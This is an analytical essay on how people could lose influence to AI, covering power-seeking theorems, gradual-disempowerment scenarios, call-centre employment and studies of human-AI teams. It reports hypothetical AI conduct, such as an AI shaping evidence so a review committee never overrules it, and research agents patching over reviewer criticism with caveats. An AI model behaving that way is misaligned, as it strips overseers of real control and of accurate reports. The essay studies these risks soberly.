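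In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues had tried to prove more generally that most possible goals favour keeping options open. In a toy case, an agent can either accept shutdown or stay on and choose among three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is assigned a reward at random, the highest reward is equally likely to fall on any of them, so the agent does better by staying on in three cases out of four. With 99 other outcomes, staying on is better in 99 cases out of 100.

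Developers do not choose an agent's goals "at random", as the theorem assumes. If they have trained an agent to accept shutdown, a count of all the goals it might have had is little evidence about the goal it has. Even *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), which argues that people could lose control to an AI that only advises them, concedes that the theorem's generality comes from the distribution of goals it assumes.

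Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds an element of truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because people can't always rank options by power without knowing the agent's goal. Whether control of a shipping line or a laboratory is worth more, for example, depends on what the agent wants. The thesis predicts more about an agent with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, which would serve almost any goal. This position seems about right. It makes Bostrom's argument a poor guide to agents that people can easily shut down or refuse resources, and a better guide to agents they can't.

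### Companies that run themselves

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story with many AI systems instead of one. Technology firms sell software that recommends business decisions, and managers find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated ones, in materials, construction and utilities, trade with one another faster than people could and form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so courts that judge harm by its effect on consumers see no reason to intervene. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are pursuing goals incompatible with human survival, people depend on them too much to stop them. The web eventually uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which the machines don't need.

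Critch tells the story three times, and the ending stays the same. The versions differ in details such as whether software replaces engineers before managers, and whether companies bypass the banks or the banks automate themselves. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where anyone who wanders off hurries to rejoin the others and it hardly matters who walks in front. Competition similarly keeps automation moving toward the same outcome whichever company takes the next step, so correcting or shutting down a single AI system would not be enough to change it.

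The argument is weakest in explaining how the companies come to have such goals. If each company's AI served its shareholders, it is hard to see why it would let them run out of drinking water. An AI chief executive could tell the board where competition was leading and propose an agreement with the other firms. Keeping people alive would also cost such a productive economy very little.

However, an AI can serve its owner more or less closely. A board that reviews every large decision keeps its AI close to its wishes, but reviews take time, and a competitor that skips them wins the contract. So each board reviews less, even though it would prefer that all boards review more. If each unreviewed decision preserved 99.99 percent of the owners' intentions and the losses compounded, about 37 percent would remain after ten thousand decisions (0.9999 to the power of 10,000). That is a worst case,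 since real errors partly cancel and a board can correct some of them. Still, the companies in Critch's story have bad goals because competition rewarded those goals, and the natural remedy is an agreement to compete less fiercely, which competition law may forbid.

### Societies that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) leave hostile goals out of their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They start by observing that economies, cultures and states give people roughly what they want, with many terrible exceptions. People bring this about deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because these systems cannot run without them. They think this dependence matters a great deal and is easy to miss, because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

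Workers have received about 60 percent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent. People can reliably buy coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas gain by supplying it, and buyers have money to spend because others need their work. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks. A calculator did the arithmetic, but people still decided what to calculate. If AI can do both, income will no longer go mainly to workers.

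Several pressures push firms to replace people with AI, besides the cost of having a person approve every step, which Gwern stressed. An expert takes years to train, but a firm can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must pay social contributions and follow safety rules for people but have few such duties for software. And if young people stop training for work they expect to vanish, firms will have to automate it.

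The result could be what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich, perhaps from shares or state payments, but make fewer and fewer of the decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Owning shares may not protect people for long. Kulveit and colleagues cite English landowners, who held most of the wealth at the start of the industrial revolution but lost their power to entrepreneurs.

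Culture has depended on people because ideas needed human minds to survive. A belief that ruined the communities holding it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a belief could become. That limit weakens once software can write, select and pass on ideas by itself, especially if it is also persuasive. An early and fairly harmless case is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts went into the training data of later models. Sydney spread partly because models could easily reproduce it. A few lines of prompting could then bring out much the same character in another company's model.

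Losses in one domain speed up losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that would have slowed the replacement. Governments that fear falling behind other countries also have reasons to allow it.

### A state that lives on AI profits

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that this need pushed rulers to become more responsive, and they point to "rentier states" that live on oil revenue and have less need to listen to their citizens. AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue. In a hypothetical country, the government taxes wages and profits alike at 30 percent, and its schools cost 3 units a year.

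| | Before AI replaces most workers | After |
|---|---|---|
| National income | 100 | 200 |
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits | 40 | 180 |
| Tax revenue | 30 | 60 |
| Revenue lost if closing the schools cuts wages by a quarter | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Revenue lost in a month-long general strike | 2.5 | 0.5 |

Closing the schools would save the state 3 units. At first it would also have lost 4.5 in tax, even if profits didn't suffer, but afterwards it would lose only 1.5. The state is now twice as rich and could easily keep the schools, and a government that cares about children will do so. But the finance ministry no longer has a selfish reason to defend them. Similarly, a general strike used to stop all production and cost a twelfth of the year's revenue, but now the machines keep running and it costs less than 1 percent.

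Elections continue, but without the state's economic need for its citizens, votes alone have to keep it responsive to them. The state may also depend less on people to enforce its rule. Police officers and soldiers can refuse orders, and a government has to be careful about harming the families they come from. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove much of that restraint and make protest easier to prevent.

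Kulveit and colleagues warn that the obvious remedy, taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income, would only shift the burden. Citizens would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their taxes and could threaten to withhold the money. Oil wealth does not always weaken democracy, however. Norway had elected governments long before it found oil and has remained a democracy, so institutions that are strong before the money arrives may survive it. If so, a country should settle who controls the AI revenue while most voters still earn wages.

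### Why obedient systems are not enough

In a hypothetical country, every AI system does what its owner wants. The companies' agents raise profits, the ministry's agents collect taxes, and the police's agents keep order. Tests of each system would find no fault. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning each system with its owner, though difficult, would not be enough. Somebody also has to keep institutions answerable to people once those institutions can run without people.

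This process can also happen without people losing their jobs. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, describes a case in which teams of people and AI outcompete people working alone, but their work expresses systematically different values from those people would have expressed by themselves. Important work would then drift away from human values even though every team included a person.

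Competition may not be necessary for people to lose influence to AI, either. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI whose only goal was people's welfare, correctly specified, could rationally leave them with only a formal power to overrule it, because losing the actual power would barely reduce their welfare as the AI measures it. For instance, an AI with the goal of reducing deaths from bad drugs might find that a review committee sometimes votes down good warnings, and present its evidence so that the committee never does so again. People would then lose influence to a system whose goal most of them would approve of.

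Kulveit and colleagues propose four kinds of response. The first is for researchers to measure human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make, and how much AI spends without supervision. The second is for governments to require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict AI ownership of assets and tax AI revenue progressively. The third is to increase people's influence through faster democratic procedures, laws that people can understand, better forecasting tools, and AI delegates that argue for individual citizens. The fourth is research into aligning whole systems of people and machines, a field that barely exists.

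They acknowledge weaknesses in their proposals. Any limit on AI sacrifices some value, so companies will try to get round it, and countries that accept limits may fall behind those that don't. They expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The AI delegates also seem to have a drawback, because a citizen who sends an AI to argue has handed over one more decision. Measurement is the most practical proposal, because people can support it without accepting the rest of the argument, and it is the only way to find out whether the rest is true.

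### Whether people would put up with it

People usually resist losing their jobs and influence. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the displacement scenario ignores this resistance. In the scenario, each loss causes another, and no feedback slows the process. He attributes the omission to technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society follows.

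Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its tradition of workers' rights and social security, may cope with the shock better than the United States, and the Chinese government can control both the technology and the news about it. He uses the term "social singularity" for the moment when people react to the expected arrival of powerful AI strongly enough to redirect its development. This could happen before the technology arrives, in which case a warning about disempowerment could help to prevent it.

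Jedlička somewhat overstates how passive people are in the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, though mainly to say that AI-equipped police may be able to stop it, and their proposals would be pointless if people could not act. A stronger reply is that resistance depends on bargaining power. The screenwriters could bargain because studios needed scripts. The machine-breakers had less to bargain with, and Jedlička grants that their direct impact was often short-lived. If AI makes labour less necessary, it weakens the bargaining power that his examples mainly rely on. Resistance would then work best early, so his critique suggests that people may be able to prevent the scenario if they act soon enough.

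Critch anticipated the rest of the reply with a version of his story in which regulators do demand detailed reports from the automated companies. But some countries loosen their rules, attract the companies and grow quickly, and the strict countries either loosen theirs too or decline. When people ask for a shutdown, governments find that they would have to fight both the companies and everyone who depends on them. Jedlička predicts a similar faction, which he calls "AI-loyalists". He admits that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out, and he thinks a failed revolt might entrench the existing order.

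The critique's remaining objection is to Kulveit and colleagues' description of the loss they fear as "global and permanent". Such a loss requires every major country to go the same way, which they expect because of competition. Rich countries have kept expensive pensions and labour laws through a century of competition, though it may have helped that healthy, educated workers were also productive. The dispute depends on how much a country would lose by keeping people in charge. Many could afford to lose a percentage point or two of income, but nobody has a good estimate of how much they would lose.

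### What has happened in call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for displacement because they have employed millions of people to do work that chatbots also do. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026), the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported in October that worldwide headcount was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Headcount had fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without such a decline, and the latest drop was the steepest.

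In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to track other office work. After the launch of ChatGPT it stalled or shrank while other office work kept growing, so a general slump is an unlikely cause. Employers' plans also suggest that AI is a cause. The chief executive of TaskUs, a large operator, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 percent. But staff cuts were not yet common a year ago. Gartner's *Survey Finds Only 20% of Customer Service Leaders Report AI-Driven Headcount Reduction* (2025) found that 55 percent of the 321 managers were handling more customers with about the same staff.

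In the Philippines, by contrast, contact-centre employment is growing. SunStar's *PH contact centers add 60K jobs amid AI* (2026) cites industry association figures of 1.68 million jobs in 2025, up from 1.62 million, and a forecast of 1.73 million for 2026. The association has an interest in good news, but a rise of that size would be hard to invent. Revenue grew by 7 percent and jobs by 4 percent, so the centres earned more per worker. One explanation from economists, reported in Fortune (2026), is that cheaper service increases demand. AI may also make it easier to trade work across borders. When eBay introduced automatic translation of its listings, exports through the site rose by 17.5 percent.

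These figures are compatible. The worldwide decline began in rich countries, and a company that halved its staff in Ohio and sent the remaining calls to Manila would add to both trends. The figures also don't isolate the effect of AI. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist JC Punongbayan notes that Philippine firms may have cut some jobs while adding others, and might have hired more people without AI. American plans to discourage offshoring could also hold back hiring. The signs are worse in India, though more in software and back-office work than in phone support. According to CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), the country's top IT firms together added a net 17 employees in nine months.

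Neither the worldwide fall nor the Philippine rise is strong evidence for or against the argument by Kulveit and colleagues. Their paper includes a simplified model in which wages first grow as AI takes over tasks and then collapse before it has taken them all. A few good years in one place and a bad year in another both fit that model, so employment totals cannot settle the matter.

### Telling displacement from ordinary automation

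Under ordinary automation, people lose tasks and some suffer for it, but they keep or find positions that let them influence what happens. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 percent of the call-centre workers who changed occupation in middle-income countries moved into technical support, software and similar fields, where median pay was higher. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money. That is a loss, but employers still need their work, and the workers can still bargain over it.

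Customers also affect a company through its call centre. Suppose fifty people ring in one week because the lid of a new kettle jams. Human staff will complain to their supervisor, start giving refunds without asking, and perhaps refuse to keep reading out the script. Software might pass on the complaints better than they would, or it might calm each caller so well that nobody at the company hears about the lid.

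Researchers could test whether automating a company's phones only replaces labour or also reduces customers' influence. They could record how long a cluster of similar complaints takes to change a product or a rule, before and after the automation, and compare the results with companies that kept their staff. They could also ask whether the company would be able to put people back on the phones within a few months. If complaints still change decisions as quickly and the company could go back, the software has only replaced labour. If calls go smoothly but complaints no longer change anything, customers have lost influence, even if headcount hasn't changed.

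The equivalent for a whole country is to watch both the share of income that goes to workers and the effect of strikes, protests and elections on policy. The wage share can fall for other reasons, such as monopoly, and workers have sometimes won part of it back by striking or voting. The warning sign would be a wage share that falls in many industries at once while output grows, in places where strikes and votes of the same size also achieve less than before.

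## Do people and AI together do better than either alone?

Call-centre workers can still bargain because employers need their work, and the same is true of the analysts, doctors and researchers who now work beside AI. If these people improve the results, employers have a reason to keep them even without a rule requiring it. Otherwise, only law, habit or the wish for someone to blame keeps them in place, and a competitor that drops them gains an advantage. Researchers have spent several years measuring whether people improve the results, and much of their apparent disagreement comes from comparing human-AI teams with different baselines.

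### Two meanings of "better"

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the early evidence. They searched 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured a task in three conditions: people alone, AI alone, and people using AI. That gave 370 comparisons, which they put on a common scale called Hedges' *g*. Apart from a small correction for small samples, it is

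g = (average of the mixed team − average of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams of people and AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23). On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the mixed team would score 6.4 points above the people and 2.3 points below the better of the two. They call a gain over people alone "augmentation" and a gain over both "synergy". Augmentation is the relevant measure for a hospital that by law needs a doctor's signature on each diagnosis. If the hospital is free to choose, it should look for synergy, because without it the hospital would do better to use only the doctors or only the AI, whichever is more accurate.

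The synergy test is slightly biased against the team because it compares the team with whichever of people or AI scored higher alone, and luck tends to make that higher score a little too high. This bias matters most where people and AI are about equally good, and it can't explain the larger losses, which came where the AI was clearly ahead. The team fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI alone beat the people alone, but beat both by 0.46 when the people were better.

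One set of experiments in the collection shows the difference clearly because the interface, participant pool and software accuracy were the same in each task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Ceiling if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying photographs of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling is the score a team would get if it chose the right answer whenever either party had it. For the reviews, both would be wrong 12 percent of the time (0.27 × 0.45) if their mistakes were unrelated, so the ceiling would be 88 percent. It would be lower if they tended to be wrong about the same reviews.

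The teams fell far short of the ceiling on reviews, and beating the software is harder than it sounds. If their errors are independent, a person and the software disagree on about 48 reviews in every 100, and the software is right about 33 of those. Someone who always defers to the software is therefore right in 69 percent of disagreements, and a person has to do better than that to add anything. The teams' overall accuracy, also 69 percent, implies that people picked the right side in only about 60 percent of disagreements. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. The participants knew birds, so they could tell when the software had misidentified one. But they were hardly better than a coin toss at spotting fake reviews, and no better at spotting the software's mistakes.

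The kind of task mattered too. On decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options, mixed teams did worse than the stronger party by 0.27. On creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did better by 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues attribute the difference to the division of labour. Someone making a picture supplies the idea and leaves the routine details to the software. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the software each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between them. Only three experiments split a task into parts beforehand and assigned each part to whoever was better at it. On average, the mixed teams in those experiments did better than the stronger party, but three experiments are too few to establish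 much.

The experimenters mostly expected confidence scores and explanations to help people use AI advice, but neither made a measurable difference. Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular team. Almost all of the evidence predates the models people now use. About 85 percent of the comparisons concerned decisions, mostly with the person making the final choice, and the study could not include tasks that neither people nor AI can do alone. The pattern by relative skill is still relevant. If it still holds, then on every task where AI overtakes people, leaving the final decision to a person in the usual way will start to reduce accuracy.

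### What a second person adds

*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. They worked on real product problems, alone or in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist, with or without a chatbot based on GPT-4. Judges rated their proposals. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher.

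One person with a chatbot did at least as well as two people without one, and once the chatbot was there, a second person added almost nothing on average. Pairs with AI did produce more of the very best proposals, which may be what matters to a company looking for one good product. With the chatbot, researchers and commercial staff both proposed a mixture of technical and commercial solutions, whereas without it each group kept to its own specialty. The experiment is evidence only of augmentation, because it didn't test the chatbot working by itself, which would have seemed an odd thing to try in 2024.

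In *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups*, Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) try to generalize about what people and AI each contribute to memory, attention and reasoning. AI retrieves vast amounts of information quickly but also makes things up, while people remember little but know context that nobody wrote down. AI can monitor thousands of items without tiring, but it handles unfamiliar cases badly, and people are better at noticing them. AI reasons fast but can be wrong with complete confidence, while people are slow and biased but have a better sense of when they are out of their depth. In the drug-safety network, this would mean that agents sort the reports and look up similar cases, while analysts decide which unusual cases justify calling the ward.

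These differences produce a gain only if people and AI make different mistakes and people trust the AI about as much as it deserves. Hemmatian and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues in which collectives of people and AI systems diagnosed patients better than either did alone when their errors were diverse. Diagnosis is a decision task, so the losses in the older experiments were not inevitable. Hemmatian and colleagues also cite work in which people and AI took turns creating something over many rounds, and the output of the mixed groups stayed varied the longest.

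They also expect the ratio of people to machines to matter. A few simple bots that behave somewhat randomly can help a group of people coordinate faster, but when people become the minority, trust and shared understanding suffer and the group does worse. If one person directs many agents, output grows with the number of agents until checking it takes up that person's whole day. Social skill seems to matter even when the partner is a machine. Socially sensitive people do better at creative work with AI, just as groups whose members were better at reading emotions scored higher in the work by Woolley and colleagues.

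Hemmatian and colleagues label much of this as conjecture, and most of the mixed-group experiments they draw on were small and short. Their list of human strengths fairly describes how people compared with the language models of a year or two ago. Whether it holds for current models has to be tested, and the richest evidence comes from research on AI itself.

### How much research agents do without help

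OpenAI estimates that agents complete 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, twice the March figure. This implies that someone had to help with or redo the other 54 percent. On tasks of four to eight hours, the unaided share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Success varies widely by type of work. OpenAI puts the unaided rate at 79 percent for monitoring training runs, 35 percent for launching them and 25 percent for writing the code that serves a finished model to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds figures of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure, and reports that work that looks finished can need a lot of correction.

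Part of the rise may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over, as OpenAI acknowledges, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). The bias could also run the other way, since researchers who start handing over harder work will see more failures from the same agent.

OpenAI also asked its researchers who had the ideas. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited every central idea to a person. Two months later, for GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them described ideas that had grown out of conversations with Codex, the company's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later stages of training and in safety monitoring still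 credited ideas only to people. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce slop, and one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

In probably the most telling answer, 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer equipped with a model from 2024. An additional colleague has become worth less to them than better software, much as the second person at Procter & Gamble added little, though this does not mean that the researchers consider themselves replaceable. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers switched to it.

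Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes a similar arrangement. Infobae reports that in August Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, meaning that it could do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. None of the measured work was done without human involvement. After an eleven-week review inside the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI. That is a large augmentation effect for a whole laboratory, but it doesn't show how the laboratory would do with fewer people, or with none.

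People still seem to be well ahead on tasks with no score to show whether an agent is on the right track. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a test based on two unpublished AI papers. The researchers who wrote them listed the main research questions, and agents got six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer them. The researchers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. They found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive, but the agents soon abandoned these based on poor or synthetic data. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never changed course afterwards. When their own AI reviewers pointed out problems, the agents added caveats instead of fixing them, and they stopped with more than half of the budget unspent.

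The test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, a supervisor could have corrected failures like these in a few minutes a day. A remark such as "that dataset is no good, try the first idea again" might have changed both projects. The test therefore gives good reason to expect synergy on open-ended research, but it didn't measure that synergy because it didn't include a supervised agent.

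### Twenty-four experts against the models

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and models design experiments and draw conclusions from the results, which is one part of the taste that OpenAI's researchers found missing. It uses eight new open-ended tasks from AI research, such as choosing training data or modelling human preferences. In each attempt, a person or a model designs the experiments and describes each one in words to a separate coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, which writes the code, runs it and reports back. The coding agent isn't told whether the designer is a person or a model. Each attempt may use 40 hours on one graphics processor.

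Twenty-four experts, who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, took part. At least two attempted each task, and the best attempt set the standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then calculated how efficiently each model used its experiments:

compute multiplier = processor hours the expert needed to reach a score ÷ hours the model needed to reach the same score

Claude Opus 5.5 scored a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), which is what a model would get if it took about 17 hours to reach the result that took the expert all 40. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 as the designer and $9,123 with an expert, mostly because experts are expensive. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months.

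This result is more direct evidence about what people contribute than a contest between people and machines would be, because the experts already had an AI to write and run their code. Jaffe and Sherburn in effect compared a person directing an AI with an AI directing an AI, and the AI director did better. But they did not let the experts use AI to design experiments or interpret results, so they did not test the team a laboratory would actually put together, an expert who discusses the next experiment with Opus 5.5.

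There is some reason to think this team would do better still. In the strongest human attempts, people first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result, and it tended to test several changes at once, while people usually tested one at a time. Here people had a better sense of what they did not yet know, as Hemmatian and colleagues would expect.

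The models also had a clear score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts always had the rule, and their results might also have dropped without it.

TasteVal's results give no sign that people supply the new ideas. An AI judge sorted the experts' submissions and 540 of the models' submissions by novelty, and found no component in either group that was absent from the published literature. Of the experts' submissions, 20 percent tuned a known recipe, 72 percent combined known parts and 8 percent modified a known part. However, forty hours may be too short for invention, and TasteVal leaves out the choice of which problem to work on.

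### Who found the enzyme

Experimenters assign the roles and can say afterwards who did what, but a dispute in September 2026 showed how hard this is in ordinary science. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) reports a biological discovery that the company's agents made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had given the agents five examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and asked them to look for interesting new ones in public databases.

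According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA*, about 950 Claude agents worked for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 enzymes, and narrowed them to 3,500 and then to 20. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats next to an enzyme's gene in a virus that infects bacteria. The pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. The agent counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. Human scientists then did all the laboratory work, and the system's function remains unknown. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, cites the agents' session records as evidence that Claude spotted the pattern by reading the DNA directly.

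A few days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The group had not published its work, but in 2023 a company he once advised filed a patent on a number of such enzymes, including the ones he had found. He had used Claude regularly for about three years and had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with it. Both groups had used the same 2022 experiment to show that the virus makes RNA from the repeats, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Irish Times.

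Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, that its biologists could not see them, and that it knew of no published description of the system. Mestre did not accuse the company of taking his work on purpose. He told CNN he thought a leak into the training data was less likely than a second explanation, that the discovery had involved "considerably more prior scientific knowledge and human direction" than the announcement suggested. The CNN story, which Scripps News carried as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, also quotes Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, who pointed out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. He thinks such agents are very good at grunt work when experts direct them.

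The agents' records are good evidence that an agent noticed the pattern, in more data than any person could read, which suggests that people are not the only ones who can spot oddities. But people chose the type of enzyme, supplied the examples, judged which candidates were worth testing in the laboratory and did the experiments. The Irish Times notes that Anthropic did not publish its exact prompts, so outsiders cannot tell how far the instructions narrowed the search. The enzyme was already known (Goel, 2026, *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*), and the claim to novelty rests on the repeats and a partner protein. Mestre says that his group had identified those too, more than a year earlier. Other specialists, including Seth Shipman of the Gladstone Institutes, had heard about the systems from him.

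Anthropic could narrow the dispute by running the search again without the five examples and with a prompt written by someone outside the field. If the agents still found the repeats, the directors' contribution would look small. Even then, nobody could separate out the contributions of the public databases, the 2022 experiment or whatever the model had learned from the writings of people like Mestre.

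Anthropic had reason to press its version because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Mestre because he had years of unpublished work at stake. The dispute over credit may discourage cooperation even after it ends. Mestre has been shutting down his projects with Claude, and Finkelstein expects many scientists to hesitate before entering unpublished results into such tools. A team of people and AI depends on people sharing what only they know, as the drug-safety network depends on the nurse, and they will share less if they expect someone else to get the credit.

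### A test that would settle it

To settle the question for a given kind of work, an experiment would have to test people alone, AI alone and both together on the same tasks, using current models and experts who have had time to learn to use them. TasteVal comes close, and would need only one more condition, in which the experts may consult Opus 5.5 about their designs. If those teams reached a multiplier well above the model's own, the experts would be contributing. An equal multiplier would mean the experts added nothing, and a lower one would mean they made the results worse, as people did when they overruled the software on hotel reviews.

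Such a test would have to be larger than the present one. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by 38 percent, but with only six tasks they could not distinguish that gain from chance. A test with so few tasks would miss an expert's contribution of the same size. A fair test would also give the model working alone the same budget as the team, because a laboratory can buy about thirty attempts by Opus 5.5 for the price of one expert attempt and keep the best.

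The tasks should also include some without a clear score, since the agents' judgement failed on those and most institutions work on tasks of that kind. A drug regulator could take archived reports from years when nobody yet knew which drugs were dangerous, and ask analysts alone, agents alone and analysts with agents to rank the suspects. It would have to disguise the drugs or choose ones whose later safety record the models could not have learned in training.

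One round would not be enough, because a team that beats this year's model may lose to next year's. The comparison should track the team's margin over AI alone across several generations of models. If the margin held steady while the models improved, people would be contributing something that better models don't replace, and firms would keep employing them out of self-interest. If it shrank towards zero even on the unscored tasks, a regulator that still wanted analysts would have to require them and fund them every year.

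## Does AI widen or narrow what a society knows?

An AI model can help a drug regulator's analysts find more dangerous drugs. But if analysts in every country consult the same model, they will tend to overlook the same drugs, and regulators will be less likely to catch what others missed. A society's knowledge depends partly on people making different mistakes, so it can shrink even as each person's work improves.

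### Why different mistakes are useful

Three people guess how many sweets are in a jar that holds 100. They say 80, 110 and 125. Their average is 105, which is closer than any of the three guesses. The social scientist Scott Page explains such results with an identity that *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) sets out:

group's squared error = average individual squared error − spread of the guesses

| Guess | Squared distance from the truth (100) | Squared distance from the group's average (105) |
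|---|---|---|
| 80 | 400 | 625 |
| 110 | 100 | 25 |
| 125 | 625 | 400 |
| Average | 375 | 350 |

The group's squared error is 375 − 350 = 25, or 5 squared. The identity holds for any set of guesses. Each person's error is the gap between their guess and the group's average plus the gap between that average and the truth. Squaring these sums and averaging them over the group cancels the cross terms, because guesses above the average balance those below it.

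*Wisdom of crowds* stresses that the identity guarantees only that a group does no worse than its average member. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) adds that more spread does not by itself reduce the group's error, because more extreme guesses also raise the individual errors. If the third person had guessed 185, the spread would have risen from 350 to 1,950 and the group's squared error from 25 to 625.

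Now suppose all three ask a chatbot, which says 110, and adopt its answer. Two of them become more accurate and the third is no less accurate, so the average individual squared error falls from 375 to 100. But the spread is now zero, and the group's squared error rises from 25 to 100. If the chatbot had said 103, the group's estimate would have improved too. To help the group, the chatbot has to be more accurate than the crowd's average, which is much harder than being more accurate than a typical member.

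### A hundred advisers worth about three

For larger groups it helps to know how strongly people's mistakes go together. Suppose that each adviser's error averages zero and has variance σ², and that the errors of any two advisers have correlation ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The average of *n* advisers then has variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

The variance of the summed errors consists of *n* variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ², and averaging divides this total by n². With 100 advisers and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the average error is 0.307σ², which makes them equivalent to 1/0.307, or about 3.3, independent advisers. A million would be equivalent to hardly more, because the number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for panels of AI judges.

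*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) applies this reasoning to forecasters. If they defer to AI, a crowd of any size provides only as many separate forecasts as there are models it consults, perhaps three to five. Those models may also make similar errors. Four models whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

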